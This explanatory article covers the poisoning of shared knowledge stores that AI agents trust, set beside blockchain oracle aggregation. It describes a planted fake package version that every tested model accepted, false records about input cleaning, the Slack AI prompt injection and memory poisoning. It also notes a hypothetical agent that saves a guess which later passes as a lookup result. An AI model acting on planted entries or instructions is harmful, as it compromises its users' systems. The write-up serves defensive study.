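# Poisoning a knowledge base that many AI agents share

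## Shared knowledge bases and the oracle problem

A shared knowledge base is a store of documents, records or notes that many AI agents read and treat as reliable. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling software tools or writing code. Companies build these stores because a model's training data ends at some date and leaves out private material, such as a company's own code. Any update, including a false entry, reaches every agent that reads the store. Poisoning means putting false or hostile content in the store to mislead those agents.

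Suppose a thousand coding agents at one company need a library called identity-client. Each looks up the latest version in the company's knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about its code. An attacker has added an entry for version 99.0.1, with a download address the attacker controls. Because 99.0.1 is the highest version number, all thousand agents install the attacker's package. Their reasoning is sound, and asking another agent would not help, because it would read the same entry. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted such an entry in a working knowledge graph of about 42 million records. The agent that queried it reported 99.0.1 as the latest version. In further trials, 30 on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models accepted the fake package all 270 times. Each trial ran a single agent and ended with its answer, so the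 thousand installations are an extrapolation.

### How retrieval works

Many stores reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a store and places them in the model's input before the model answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ingest: software gathers documents from wikis, web pages or uploads and cuts them into passages.
2. Index: a model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database stores the results.
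3. Retrieve: when a question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too and picks the few passages whose numbers lie closest.
4. Generate: the system puts those passages into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer from both.

A passage only has to be close in meaning to the query to be retrieved. Schneider (2026) points out in *RAG security* that engineers built these databases for fast similarity search, without attackers in mind. Other stores don't use embeddings. In the identity-client case, the agents sent a structured database query through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to tools and data, and received the matching records as the result of a tool call.

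Developers and models both usually trust retrieved text more than a user's message. Developers filter what users type, since a user may be hostile, but let the store's contents into the same prompt unchecked because, as Schneider describes the attitude, it is all internal data. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions accompanied by assertions that the prompt attributed to either the user or a document. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthened the preference. When a model could answer correctly on its own but a document asserted a wrong answer, it kept its right answer only 31% of the time on average, compared with 41% when the wrong assertion came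 from the user. Those models, from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, are now old. There are also exceptions, and *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models gave a user's assertions too much weight even though outside evidence contradicted them.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on a made-up task: report the colour code of an item, or abstain. When a false code arrived as a tool result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test. The model never adopted the same claim when it appeared only in one of the model's own earlier messages. But when the user announced two records beforehand and told the model to inspect both, a false code succeeded in all 60 trials as plain text and in 57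 of 60 as a tool result. Plausibly, the model followed whatever text somebody had presented as the record to consult, rather than trusting tool results in particular, and a shared store presents all of its contents as records to consult.

An agent's deference is how readily it adopts a store's contents over its own knowledge or other evidence, and it varies with the model and the question. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 never accepted a false security claim in plain text but always accepted it through a tool, while the channel made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. The nine models they tested accepted the claim in all 269 valid trials when asked a yes-or-no question. When the researchers instead asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%.

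### Kinds of store and kinds of error

How an attacker gets into a store depends on who can write to it. In a curated document collection, such as a company's manuals or internal wiki, staff choose the contents, so an attacker has to be an insider, trick one, or tamper with documents before the store ingests them. A registry accepts contributions from outsiders, so an attacker can simply submit one. Context Hub and cq, two knowledge stores for agents in public use, both work this way. An agent memory holds notes that agents save while working, for later sessions or other agents to read, and an attacker may not need access to it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can come across a manipulated web page during routine browsing, summarise it into a note, and act on the note weeks later in an unrelated session.

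Some bad entries contain false claims. In another of their scenarios, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added three linked records to the graph, describing a function that cleaned a program's user input before it reached the database. No such function existed. Before the records were added, the agent answered that it could not confirm any cleaning on this path. Afterwards, it concluded that the risk of SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input, "appears to be mitigated". A filter that searches for malicious commands would have found nothing in those records.

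Other entries carry hidden instructions. In August 2024, security researchers disclosed that Slack AI, an assistant that answers from a company's chat messages, could retrieve a message that an attacker had posted in a public channel and follow the instructions inside it, producing a phishing link that leaked data from the user's conversation. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace. According to Schneider, Slack deployed a patch on the day it acknowledged the flaw and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

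Honest errors in a knowledge base can cause harm without an attacker. After several outages in its online store in early 2026, Amazon said that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) relays a more complicated account from the Financial Times, in which an internal document first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon denies that AI caused the outage and blames systems that let a user's error spread too far. The advice also had an effect only because an engineer acted on it. In a fleet, meaning many agents in operation at once, the same page could lead to many actions without a person involved.

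Agents can produce such errors themselves. Bronder describes a hypothetical agent that reads part of a thread, guesses that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves the guess. Four days later, a new session retrieves the note with a record number and a timestamp, and the guess now looks like the result of a lookup. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that a user's tentative claim can appear as fact in a summary.

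### The oracle problem

Blockchain engineers met this kind of dependence earlier. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep jointly. Each node reruns every transaction to verify it. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger. For example, it might lend money against collateral and sell the collateral if its price falls. It needs the price to do this but cannot look it up. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that if every node asked a website, the answers would differ from moment to moment and the nodes could no longer verify one another's results. Contracts therefore run only on data already in the ledger, and an outside service, called an oracle, has to put the price there.

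This arrangement creates the oracle problem. A contract can check who signed an entry, when it arrived, and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it was true in the first place. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, notes that a blockchain can guarantee the integrity of data but not its truth. Better cryptography does not solve this, because proving that a message arrived unaltered does not prove that the sender was right. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) even argues that an oracle creates truth more than it transfers it, since contracts treat whatever it publishes as fact. A contract with flawless code is therefore still unsafe if the parties that report to it are unreliable.

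An agent that reads a shared store is in much the same position. It may notice that an entry is malformed or contradicts neighbouring entries, but it cannot tell from the store alone whether version 99.0.1 exists.

### Six stages from source to action

Eskandari and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: Oracles from the Ground Truth to Market Manipulation*, break an oracle into modules, from the source where a fact is first read, through the parties that relay it, to the rule that combines their reports. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) describes how price oracles repeatedly fetch raw data from exchanges, clean it, combine it and submit the result to a contract. Combining these modules with the steps of retrieval gives one pipeline that covers both oracles and shared knowledge bases.

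| Stage | Price oracle | Shared knowledge store | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | An exchange where trades set the price | A web page, code repository or user's message | Trade to move the price; edit the page |
| Reporter | A node that reads exchanges and submits a value | A crawler, contributor or agent that submits a claim | Lie, steal a reporter's key, or pose as many reporters |
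| Aggregation | A median or similar rule that turns many values into one | Review, voting or merging, and often nothing | Exploit a weak rule or outnumber the honest reporters |
| Published entry | The value in the oracle's contract | The record that agents can look up | Overwrite the entry directly, or block its update |
| Retrieval | A contract reads the current value | A search or query selects records for the model | Write text that matches the expected question |
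| Action | The contract lends, trades or liquidates | The agent answers, installs, buys or writes code | Profit from the resulting mistake |

Source and reporter need separate names because an honest reporter will still relay false data from a corrupted source. *DORA* (2023), a design for an oracle network, plans separately for source failures and reporter failures. It notes that most data sources do not sign their data, which makes it hard for anyone further along to prove what a source published. The lending platform bZx lost money to an attack on its price source, the exchange KyberSwap, that did not require any reporter to lie. The attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, to distort the exchange rate on KyberSwap, and then borrowed ether against collateral that bZx overvalued. A trader attacked Mango Markets in a comparable way in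 2022. An attacker can do the equivalent to a knowledge store by editing a web page that the store ingests.

Reporters can also fail through laziness. Eskandari and colleagues describe mirroring, in which a reporter copies another's submission to avoid the work of checking, so one observation is counted several times. A bad aggregation rule can do even more damage. The trading platform Synthetix took the mean of two price feeds, an attacker inflated one of them a thousandfold, and the platform lost several million dollars. Oracle networks such as Chainlink gather reports from many parties to avoid depending on any one of them. Many document collections don't aggregate reports. A document is added because one person or one crawler submitted it, and if passages are weighed against each other, the model does so as it answers.

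An attacker with write access can skip the early stages, as Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did. The agents connected to the graph through a shared database session without separate permissions for each user, so anyone who could log in could change records. Published entries can also be wrong without an attacker. In March 2020, congestion on the Ethereum blockchain kept reporters from updating prices for the lending system MakerDAO, and when the updates arrived, the reported price jumped and set off mass liquidations.

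The two fields differ most in retrieval. A contract reads a value from a known address, and its main risk is failing to verify who answered. The insurance service Nexus Mutual, for example, once had code that would have accepted updates from anyone. A similarity search ranks passages against one another, so an attacker has to write an entry that outranks the legitimate ones for a particular question. That entry may never appear for any other question, so the store's owner is unlikely to find it by chance. The damage depends on what the agent that reads the entry is free to do. An agent that drafts answers for a person to review can do less harm than one that installs software unsupervised.

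### Where prices and written claims differ

Price reports can be sorted by value, so an oracle can take the median, which a few extreme values will change little. Sentences can't be sorted this way. For non-numeric data, Eskandari and colleagues suggest the mode, the most common value, which works when reporters choose from a fixed list, such as the candidates in an election. But free text seldom repeats word for word, and two statements can share most of their words and still disagree. Comparing reports can be difficult even for yes-or-no questions. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), on the prediction market Polymarket, stresses that the question, the source and the rule for edge cases must all identify the same proposition. Financial figures need some of this care too, since reporters must agree on the measure and the period before they can usefully compare volatility statistics.

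On the NEST oracle, a reporter has to back an exchange rate with an offer to trade at it, such as 10 ether for 39,000 units of a token that tracks the dollar. Anyone who spots a mistake can profit by taking the offer, which gives people an incentive to correct wrong prices. This works only for exchange rates between tokens on the blockchain, and an attacker who is willing to spend money can still push the price. A knowledge base record that wrongly states that a function cleans its input comes with no such offer, so agents that spot the error don't have this incentive to correct it.

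Errors also tend to last longer in a knowledge store than in a price feed. Price feeds refresh on a schedule, so a false value is soon replaced, although even a short interval may be enough to drain a lending pool. A false entry in a knowledge store stays until somebody changes it, possibly for months, and Lin and colleagues note that agents can recall a poisoned memory in any number of later sessions. Once someone finds the entry, however, the store's owner can easily delete it, whereas data that a blockchain has finalised are much harder to change or remove.

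Written entries can carry instructions as well as facts, and a language model receives both in the same stream of text. A contract that uses a price feed does arithmetic with whatever number it receives, so price feeds have no equivalent of the Slack attack.

Agents have one advantage over contracts: they can find an entry implausible. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave their false records clumsy names such as hack_sanitize_v2, none of the three models they tested believed them, and planted examples of plainly insecure code persuaded models in at most 20% of trials. When the names followed the graph's conventions, acceptance of the false security claim rose back to 100%. The models were reacting to how an entry looked, which doesn't protect them against a false entry that looks ordinary.

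## What the median of many reporters guarantees

Chainlink, the largest oracle provider, publishes the median of its reporters' prices using a protocol called Off-Chain Reporting. *Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) reports that Chainlink's networks protected 68% of the money that relied on any oracle in May 2025. The protocol comes with a proof that a limited number of liars cannot push the published price outside the range of prices that honest reporters submit. But honest prices can differ widely in a fast market, and honest reporters who share a corrupted source can all be wrong.

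### Off-Chain Reporting step by step

Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2021), in *Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol*, describe a network of n reporters, of which up to f may be Byzantine, meaning that they may behave in any way at all, including lying in concert. The network normally has n = 3f + 1 reporters, so four reporters can tolerate one liar. The feed for the price of ether in dollars (ETH/USD) has 31 reporters and can tolerate ten. They do most of their work off the blockchain because contracts charge a fee for every message, and one combined report costs less than 31 separate ones. Each round has five steps:

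1. Choose a leader: a formula whose results look random to outsiders picks one reporter to lead the next few rounds. If the leader makes no progress for about 30 seconds, the others replace it.
2. Observe: the leader asks every reporter for the price. Each one reads its own sources, signs the value with a cryptographic key and sends it back. The signature stops the leader from altering the value.
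3. Wait: once the leader has 2f + 1 signed values, it starts a grace period of about two seconds, in which late values still count. It cannot insist on hearing from everyone, because f liars might never answer. The grace period exists because reporters earn a fee for each value in the list, and slow ones would otherwise lose it.
4. Attest: the leader sorts the values and sends the list to all reporters. Each one checks the signatures, the sorting, and that at least 2f + 1 different reporters contributed. If an update is due, it signs the list.
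5. Publish: once more than f reporters have signed the same list, at least one of the signers must be honest. Reporters then send the list to the contract at staggered times, to avoid paying for duplicates. The contract checks the signatures and stores the median as the price.

An update is due when enough time has passed since the last one or the price has moved far enough. For ETH/USD, the thresholds are one hour and 0.5%. For BNB, another cryptocurrency, the normal interval is 24 hours. These conditions also stop a group of dishonest reporters from flooding the contract with pointless reports to collect the fees.

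*Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that keeps the leader and the grace period, and still takes the median of more than 2f values for numbers.

### Why liars cannot push the median past honest values

The honest range runs from the lowest to the highest value that honest reporters observe. The validity property is that the published median lies within this range as long as no more than f reporters are Byzantine.

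If at least 2f + 1 reporters each submit a value and at most f of them are liars, the median cannot fall outside the range of the honest values. Suppose it were higher than every honest value. At least f + 1 values are at or above the median, so all of those would have to come from liars, but there are at most f liars. The same argument rules out a median below every honest value.

Suppose three honest reporters submit 100, 101 and 102, and a fourth lies and submits 1,000,000. When the number of values is even, the contract takes the upper of the two middle ones, which here is 102. The mean would have been about 250,000. The liar would have got the same result by submitting 103, so exaggerating more gains nothing. If the fourth reporter had truthfully submitted 101, the median would have been 101, so the lie did raise the price, but it could not raise it above the highest honest value.

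Values as absurd as this do turn up. Zhai and colleagues found these in the lists that reporters submitted for ETH/USD:

| Outlying values, in dollars | Range of the other values in the same list |
|---|---|
| 1,639.27 | 3,273.99 to 3,278.50 |
| 1,654.79 and 1,689.83 | 3,284.27 to 3,290.16 |
| 4,810.35 and 4,813.19 | 3,843.08 to 3,872.82 |
| 21,759,587,641 and 21,759,587,647 | 3,862.99 to 3,891.01 |
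| 27,047,822,019 and 27,047,822,020 | 3,861.71 to 3,891.84 |

In the last of these lists, using the mean of the 31 values would have set the price of ether at about 1.7 billion dollars. The median was one of the 29 ordinary values. The cause of the outliers is unknown because finding it would require the reporters' internal logs. But the values in the billions come in nearly identical pairs, which suggests that two reporters shared a faulty source or piece of software. If 16 of the 31 had shared it, the median would also have been in the billions.

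The proof covers at most ten liars in a network of 31. Eleven colluding reporters could outnumber the honest ones in a list of 21, the shortest the protocol allows. They could also supply all the signatures the contract requires.

### How far apart honest prices can be

If honest reporters agree to within a few cents, the validity property leaves liars almost nothing to gain. To find out how closely honest reporters agree in practice, Zhai and colleagues collected all 84,097 ETH/USD lists that Chainlink's contract on the Ethereum blockchain recorded between March 2021 and June 2025.

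They could not tell directly which values were honest, so they filtered the lists in two stages. They first dropped the 13.46% of lists that had fewer than 31 values, since a missing value might be a sign of misbehaviour. In each of the remaining 72,777 lists, they measured the narrowest spread that contained any 21 values. They assumed that at least 21 reporters were honest, so the honest values in a list must differ by at least that much. The largest such spread was 8.51% of the price, which they took as the most that honest reporters would plausibly disagree. They then discarded the 66 lists in which the gap between the highest value and the 21st, or between the 11th and the lowest, exceeded 8.51%. This left 72,711 lists.

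The widest honest range in these lists ran from 3,076.76 to 3,510.31 dollars, a spread equal to 13.13% of the median. At the time, the price of ether on Sushiswap, an exchange that runs on the blockchain, changed by 10.59% within 13 blocks, or roughly three minutes. Honest reporters who read different exchanges a few seconds apart could therefore differ by hundreds of dollars.

A liar who stayed within the tolerance would have passed the filter and made the honest range look wider than it was. Zhai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with nine stricter tolerances, and the maximum was 13.13% every time.

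### How liars move the price within the honest range

When the leader is honest, liars can only submit false values. In a sorted list of 31 values, the median is the 16th. If a reporter who observed a low price submits a very high one instead, the values above the true observation move down a place, and the former 17th value becomes the median. A liar whose true observation was already near the top does not move the median. The effect of ten liars varies because they do not control where their true observations fall, but on average they shift the median by about seven places.

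A dishonest leader can also leave values out. It needs only 21 of the 31 values, so it can raise the price by dropping the ten lowest. The list then contains the ten false values and the eleven highest honest ones, and its median is the highest honest value. In the four-reporter example, a liar who wants a low price submits 0. An honest leader would publish 0, 100, 101 and 102, with a median of 101. If the liar is the leader, it omits 102, and the median falls to 100, the lowest honest value. The other reporters cannot detect this, because the leader can claim that the missing value never arrived. With ten liars among 31 reporters, a liar leads about a third of the time.

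Zhai and colleagues simulated both attacks on all 72,711 lists, treating every recorded value as honest and averaging over the places where the liars' true observations might fall:

| Leader | Largest rise in price | Largest fall | Rise exceeded in 1% of updates | Rise exceeded in 10% of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.57% | 3.07% | 0.55% | 0.17% |
| Dishonest | 8.47% | 6.79% | 1.58% | 0.49% |

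The 8.47% figure depends on the filter's tolerance. It drops to 6.06% at the strictest setting, which is still twelve times the price move that triggers an update. In nine updates out of ten, however, even a dishonest leader with nine accomplices would raise the price by less than half a percent on average. The attack also requires control of ten reporters that Chainlink itself selected, since outsiders cannot currently join its price networks. These results come from a simulation, and the study includes no report of a real attack.

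The large deviations occur when prices move fast, which is also when borrowers' collateral loses value and lending platforms sell it. While the price from the list with the 13.13% range was in force, the lending platform Aave carried out 13 liquidations with ether as collateral. In a liquidation, an outsider repays a borrower's debt and receives collateral worth that amount plus a 5% bonus, so a lower ether price means more ether for the same debt. Zhai and colleagues calculated that ten liars, including the leader, could have pushed the price down enough to give the liquidators an extra 152 ether on average (about $490,000), or up enough to give them 137 ether less.

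The researchers' other example is the Ethereum Name Service, which rents out names on the blockchain, sets its fees in dollars and collects them in ether. They applied the attack to 4,465,424 payments made between April 2022 and June 2025. A reported ether price that was always too high would have cost the service 387,000 to 1.94 million dollars, depending on whether the leaders were honest. One that was always too low would have made it overcharge customers by 436,000 to 3.29 million dollars. The lying reporters would have had to manipulate every relevant update for three years, and the money would have been spread over millions of small payments. The Aave case is more realistic, because a liquidator who colluded with the reporters could have collected the gain at once.

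### Proposed repairs

Removing the grace period would stop the leader from choosing values, but slower reporters would lose fees. Encryption that hid the values from the leader until the list was complete would also work, but Zhai and colleagues leave its design to future research.

One suggested way to limit the effect of false values is to lower the share of liars that the network has to tolerate. In simulations without the grace period, the largest average rise was 7.85% with the present ratio of n = 3f + 1 (n reporters, f liars), 2.83% with n = 5f + 1 and 1.96% with n = 6f + 1. With 31 reporters, the last two ratios allow for only six and five liars. To tolerate ten, as it does now, the network would need 51 or 61 reporters.

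They also propose replacing the median with a rule from the 1980s by the computer scientist Danny Dolev and colleagues. The contract would discard the f highest and f lowest values, then average the lowest remaining value and every f-th value after it. Without the grace period, the highest and lowest prices that liars could produce would then differ by at most a third of the honest range when n = 5f + 1, and a quarter when n = 6f + 1. With the median, that difference can approach the full honest range. In a test with 25 values, the new rule used about 5% more gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation.

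*Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) describes a stricter property than validity, called median validity, under which the result lies at most t places from the median of the honest values, where t is the maximum number of liars. This property helps only when a network has more than the minimum number of reporters needed to tolerate t liars. At the minimum, such as 31 reporters with ten liars, there are 21 honest values, and the range of ten places on either side of their median includes all of them.

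*DORA* instead accepts a looser guarantee in order to tolerate more liars. It can work with 2f + 1 reporters, so 21 could tolerate ten liars. It looks for a cluster of values that are within a set distance of one another, and the cluster must be large enough to include at least one honest value. The result may fall outside the honest range, but by at most that distance. When honest values are too far apart to form a cluster, the protocol falls back on 3f + 1 reporters. *DORA* found that honest prices are very close most of the time, and the data from Zhai and colleagues are consistent with this, except in the volatile moments when an attack would be most profitable.

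Zhai and colleagues reported their findings to Chainlink before publication. Their paper does not mention a response, and Chainlink does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Many reporters, few sources

The validity proof does not involve the true price. Breidenbach and colleagues expect reporters to observe "noisy versions of a real-world value", but their analysis does not depend on this. Suppose the true price is 100 and a corrupted source shows 500 to every reporter. The honest reporters all submit 500, so the contract publishes 500. That value is within the range of honest reports, so the protocol has met its guarantee. The attacks on bZx and Mango Markets both exploited this lack of a check against the true price.

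*The 3 Levels of Data Aggregation in Chainlink Price Feeds* describes how Chainlink tries to prevent this by combining data at three levels. Data companies such as CoinGecko collect prices from many exchanges, give more weight to exchanges with more trade, and remove outliers. Each reporter takes the median of several such companies' prices. The network then takes the median of the reporters' values. A distorted price on one small exchange should therefore have little effect, and one faulty data company should not change a reporter's value much.

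These layers help less if the reporters all use the same few data companies. Suppose 31 reporters each take the median price from the same three companies, and an attacker corrupts two of the companies. All 31 reporters then submit a false price, and adding another hundred who use the same companies would not correct it. Chainlink's account includes no figures on how much the reporters' sources overlap. The data companies may also share sources. If all three take most of their data from the same exchange, they can amount to one independent source.

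Shared sources can even make a network look safer. Zhai and colleagues point out that reporters who share sources tend to submit similar values, which leaves liars less room to move the median. If all reporters read one source at the same moment, the honest range shrinks to a point. Lying reporters then can't move the median, but whoever controls the source can set it to any price. A narrow honest range is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if the reporters' sources are independent.

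To protect against both corrupted reporters and corrupted sources, a network needs a separate limit for each. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (2025) allows up to a third of the reporters and up to half of the sources to be Byzantine, and requires the result to represent the range of values from honest sources. It also allows for a source that shows different values to different reporters. To outvote the corrupted sources, the network consults one more than twice their maximum number. If up to two of nine sources may be corrupted, it consults five.

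The counting argument then applies twice. At least three of the five sources are honest, so the median of the five falls within the range of the honest sources' values. Each honest reporter submits such a median, and the network's median lies between the honest reporters' values, so it falls within the same range. This assumes that no more than two sources fail. If four of the five resell data from one exchange, a single attack on that exchange breaks the assumption.

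Consulting more sources takes time and money. *SEMSO* (2024), a design for an oracle that reads several sources, warns that repeated fetching slows the system and can discourage reporters from taking part. A reporter can have a perfect record of promptly relaying a bad source, and the paper notes that two common safeguards, reputation scores for reporters and signatures that require several of them to cooperate, do not ensure that the sources are diverse or authentic.

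The reverse case, with a reliable source and unreliable reporters, is much easier. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) assumes a source that always answers correctly. Honest reporters can then learn the right data even if most reporters lie, because each can ask the source directly, and cooperation only reduces the number of queries. If the source is corrupted, no number of honest reporters can make up for it.

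Reporters can share software too. Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover a software error that takes down the whole network at once. In 2021 they kept Chainlink's previous protocol as a fallback for that case.

In these terms, the thousand agents in the identity-client example are a thousand reporters with one source.

### What validity could mean for written claims

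Off-Chain Reporting is no longer limited to numbers. In the version Breidenbach and colleagues described in 2025, developers can write a plug-in that sets which observations are acceptable and how to combine them. The protocol ensures that honest reporters agree on one outcome, but the quality of that outcome depends on the combining rule. The rule must also be deterministic, meaning every reporter gets the same result from the same observations. A language model that judges whether two sentences agree may answer differently from one run to the next, so it could not serve as the rule without further controls.

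Some written claims contain parts that can be ordered, such as version numbers. If four reporters with independent sources give the latest version of a library as 4.1.9, 4.2.0, 4.2.0 and 99.0.1, the median rule from the price feed selects 4.2.0 and excludes the fake version. Download addresses have no such order, so they have no median. If the version and address were chosen separately, the published record might combine one reporter's version with another's address, a pairing that nobody submitted.

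Restoring an order by converting sentences into embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval systems use, would not guarantee a true result. Computer scientists have extended validity from single numbers to points in space by requiring the result to lie in the region that the honest points enclose. But a point between the embeddings of two true sentences need not correspond to any sentence, let alone a true one.

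A weaker kind of validity doesn't require values to be ordered. Augustine and colleagues explain that in classic Byzantine agreement, a result is valid if at least one honest participant held it at the start. The network could apply this to written claims by publishing a record only if at least f + 1 reporters submit the same one, since at least one of them must be honest. With four reporters and one liar, two matching records would be enough.

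This rule lets a liar get an honest reporter's mistake published. Suppose two honest reporters submit 4.2.0, and a third has read an outdated page and submits 4.1.9. If the liar also submits 4.1.9, each version has two supporters and qualifies. The network could instead require 2f + 1 matching records, which is three out of four. Two conflicting records can't both reach that number unless an honest reporter supports both. But by staying silent, the liar could then block any update that the honest reporters don't all support.

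Augustine and colleagues use a method that could settle such ties. If at least t reporters are known to be honest and correctly informed, the network can discard every answer given by fewer than t reporters, and the right answer must be among those left. It then finds a point where two remaining answers differ and checks it at the source, which eliminates at least one of them. With k answers left, k − 1 checks are enough. In the example, one look at the library's official release page would decide between 4.1.9 and 4.2.0. The method only works if the source is trustworthy, and it counts two answers as the same only if they match character for character. This is why most proposals for voting over documents first have to decide what counts as the same answer.

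Fixed questions avoid the problem of wording, but liars can still exploit honest disagreement. Suppose 31 reporters vote on whether a function cleans its input, and ten of them lie. If the 21 honest reporters agree, they win 21 to 10. If they split 15 to 6 in favour of "no", the ten liars can vote with the six, and "yes" wins 16 to 15. The result is valid in the classic sense, since some honest reporters voted for it. A price feed whose honest reporters disagree might be off by a few percent, whereas this vote would produce the opposite of what most honest reporters found.

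## How a shared source changes the attacker's gain and the risk of joint failure

An attacker who corrupts a shared source can profit from every reader at once, and the readers then fail together. Oracle researchers measure the attacker's side with the cost of manipulation, the least money an attacker must lose to move an oracle's output by a given amount. Statisticians have a measure for the readers' side, the effective number, which is how many independent judges a group of correlated judges is worth.

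### What it costs to move a price

Some oracles read prices from automated trading pools. A pool is a smart contract that holds reserves of two tokens and trades one for the other with anyone. In a constant-product pool, such as those on the exchange Uniswap v2, every trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. If the pool holds X ether and Y dollars, its price is Y/X dollars per ether. Buying ether adds dollars to the pool and removes ether, which raises the price.

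Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, define the cost of manipulation for such oracles as the smallest loss with which an attacker can move the reported price by a factor of at least r, up or down. They value the attacker's trades at the fair price, which they assume the attack does not affect. For a single pool that starts at the fair price, the cost follows in three steps:

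1. To multiply the price by r without changing the product, the dollar reserve must grow to Y√r and the ether reserve must shrink to X/√r.
2. The attacker therefore pays in Y(√r − 1) dollars and takes out X(1 − 1/√r) ether. At the fair price of Y/X, that ether is worth Y(1 − 1/√r) dollars.
3. The loss is the difference between the two amounts, Y(√r + 1/√r − 2).

Müller and colleagues give the same formula. Dividing the price by r costs as much as multiplying it by r. For a pool with $1 million on the dollar side, the costs before fees are:

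| Price multiplied by | Dollars paid in | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | $5,000 | $25 |
| 1.1 | $49,000 | $2,300 |
| 2 | $414,000 | $121,000 |
| 4 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 | $9,000,000 | $8,100,000 |

To quadruple the price, the attacker pays $1 million into the pool and receives half of its ether, worth $500,000 at the fair price, for a loss of $500,000. Small price changes cost very little because the loss from them grows roughly with the square of the change. Once the price has tripled, each further dollar of increase costs less than the one before.

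The formula assumes the attacker leaves the pool distorted, so that other traders can profit by pushing the price back. An attacker who can reverse the trade before anyone else acts recovers the whole stake except for fees. This is possible when a lending platform reads the pool's price in the middle of a transaction, and a flash loan can supply the capital. A fee of 0.3% would add only about $3,000 to the $1 million purchase. Holding a false price for longer costs more because other traders keep pushing it back. Müller and colleagues therefore propose comparing the cost of holding a distortion for a given time with the most anyone could gain from it in that time. An oracle has a good safety margin only if the cost is much larger than the gain.

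### Means and medians over several pools

Suppose an oracle takes the plain median of the prices in three pools with dollar reserves of $10,000, $10,000 and $10 million. Two of the three pools decide the median, so an attacker can quadruple the reported price by moving the prices in the two small pools, which costs $10,000. If the oracle weights each pool by its reserves, the attacker has to move the price in the large pool, which costs $5 million. Müller and colleagues prove that this weighting maximizes the minimum cost of attacking a median, for any size of price distortion.

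Reserves are the best weights for a mean only when the distortion is small. For small distortions, a mean is also harder to move than a median, because every pool counts towards the mean, while the median changes once half of the weight has moved. For large distortions, the mean is easier to move. For example, if two pools hold $1 million and $99 million and are weighted by reserves, an attacker can quadruple the mean by raising the price in the small pool 301-fold, which costs $15.4 million. Quadrupling the median requires quadrupling the price in the large pool, which costs $49.5 million.

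These results assume that the pools are independent. If traders instantly even out any price difference between pools, the attacker has to move the price in all of them, and the cost depends only on their total reserves. The mean and median then give the same price.

A store that accepts a claim because most web pages agree on it has a problem similar to the one in the three-pool example. A page set up in ten minutes counts as much as a software library's official release page, so an attacker will choose to create or edit the pages that take the least effort. Giving more weight to pages that are harder to corrupt would help, but a web page has no equivalent of a pool's reserve from which to calculate that weight.

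### When an attack on a fleet pays

A simple model applies the comparison of cost and gain to fleets. An attack pays when:

agents × deference × gain per agent > cost of the attack

The number of agents includes only those that retrieve the false entry, and deference is the share of those agents that act on it. Suppose 1,000 agents look up identity-client, half of them install the version in the store, and each installation is worth $20 to the attacker. The expected gain is $10,000. If planting the entry costs $2,000, the attack is profitable with any fleet of more than 200 agents. With 10,000 agents the gain rises to $100,000, but the attacker still needs only one entry. These amounts are illustrative, and the true gain and cost depend on the system.

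Attacking a trading pool costs more when its reserves are larger. This protects an oracle only as long as the reserves keep pace with the amount of money that depends on the price, which they did not at Mango Markets. A knowledge store lacks even this partial protection, because writing a false entry takes the same effort however many agents will read it.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar condition. They are Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, and their preliminary monograph mainly concerns financial agents that run on the same underlying model, though it also covers poisoned software dependencies. Their attacker chooses between a component that the whole fleet shares and a single target outside it. The shared component is the better choice once the number of agents exceeds:

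K* = (cost of shared attack + expected penalty − cost of single attack + value of single target) / value per agent

In the identity-client example, the value per agent is $10, because half of the agents install a package worth $20. If the attacker could instead spend $100 on a single target worth $500, and expected no penalty, K* would be 240 agents. An expected penalty of $5,000, for instance because attacks on prominent targets attract investigators, would raise K* to 740. Better protection of the shared component also raises the threshold, but if costs are fixed, a large enough fleet will always exceed it. This conclusion, and therefore the theorem, depends on the assumption that the prize grows with the fleet and the cost does not.

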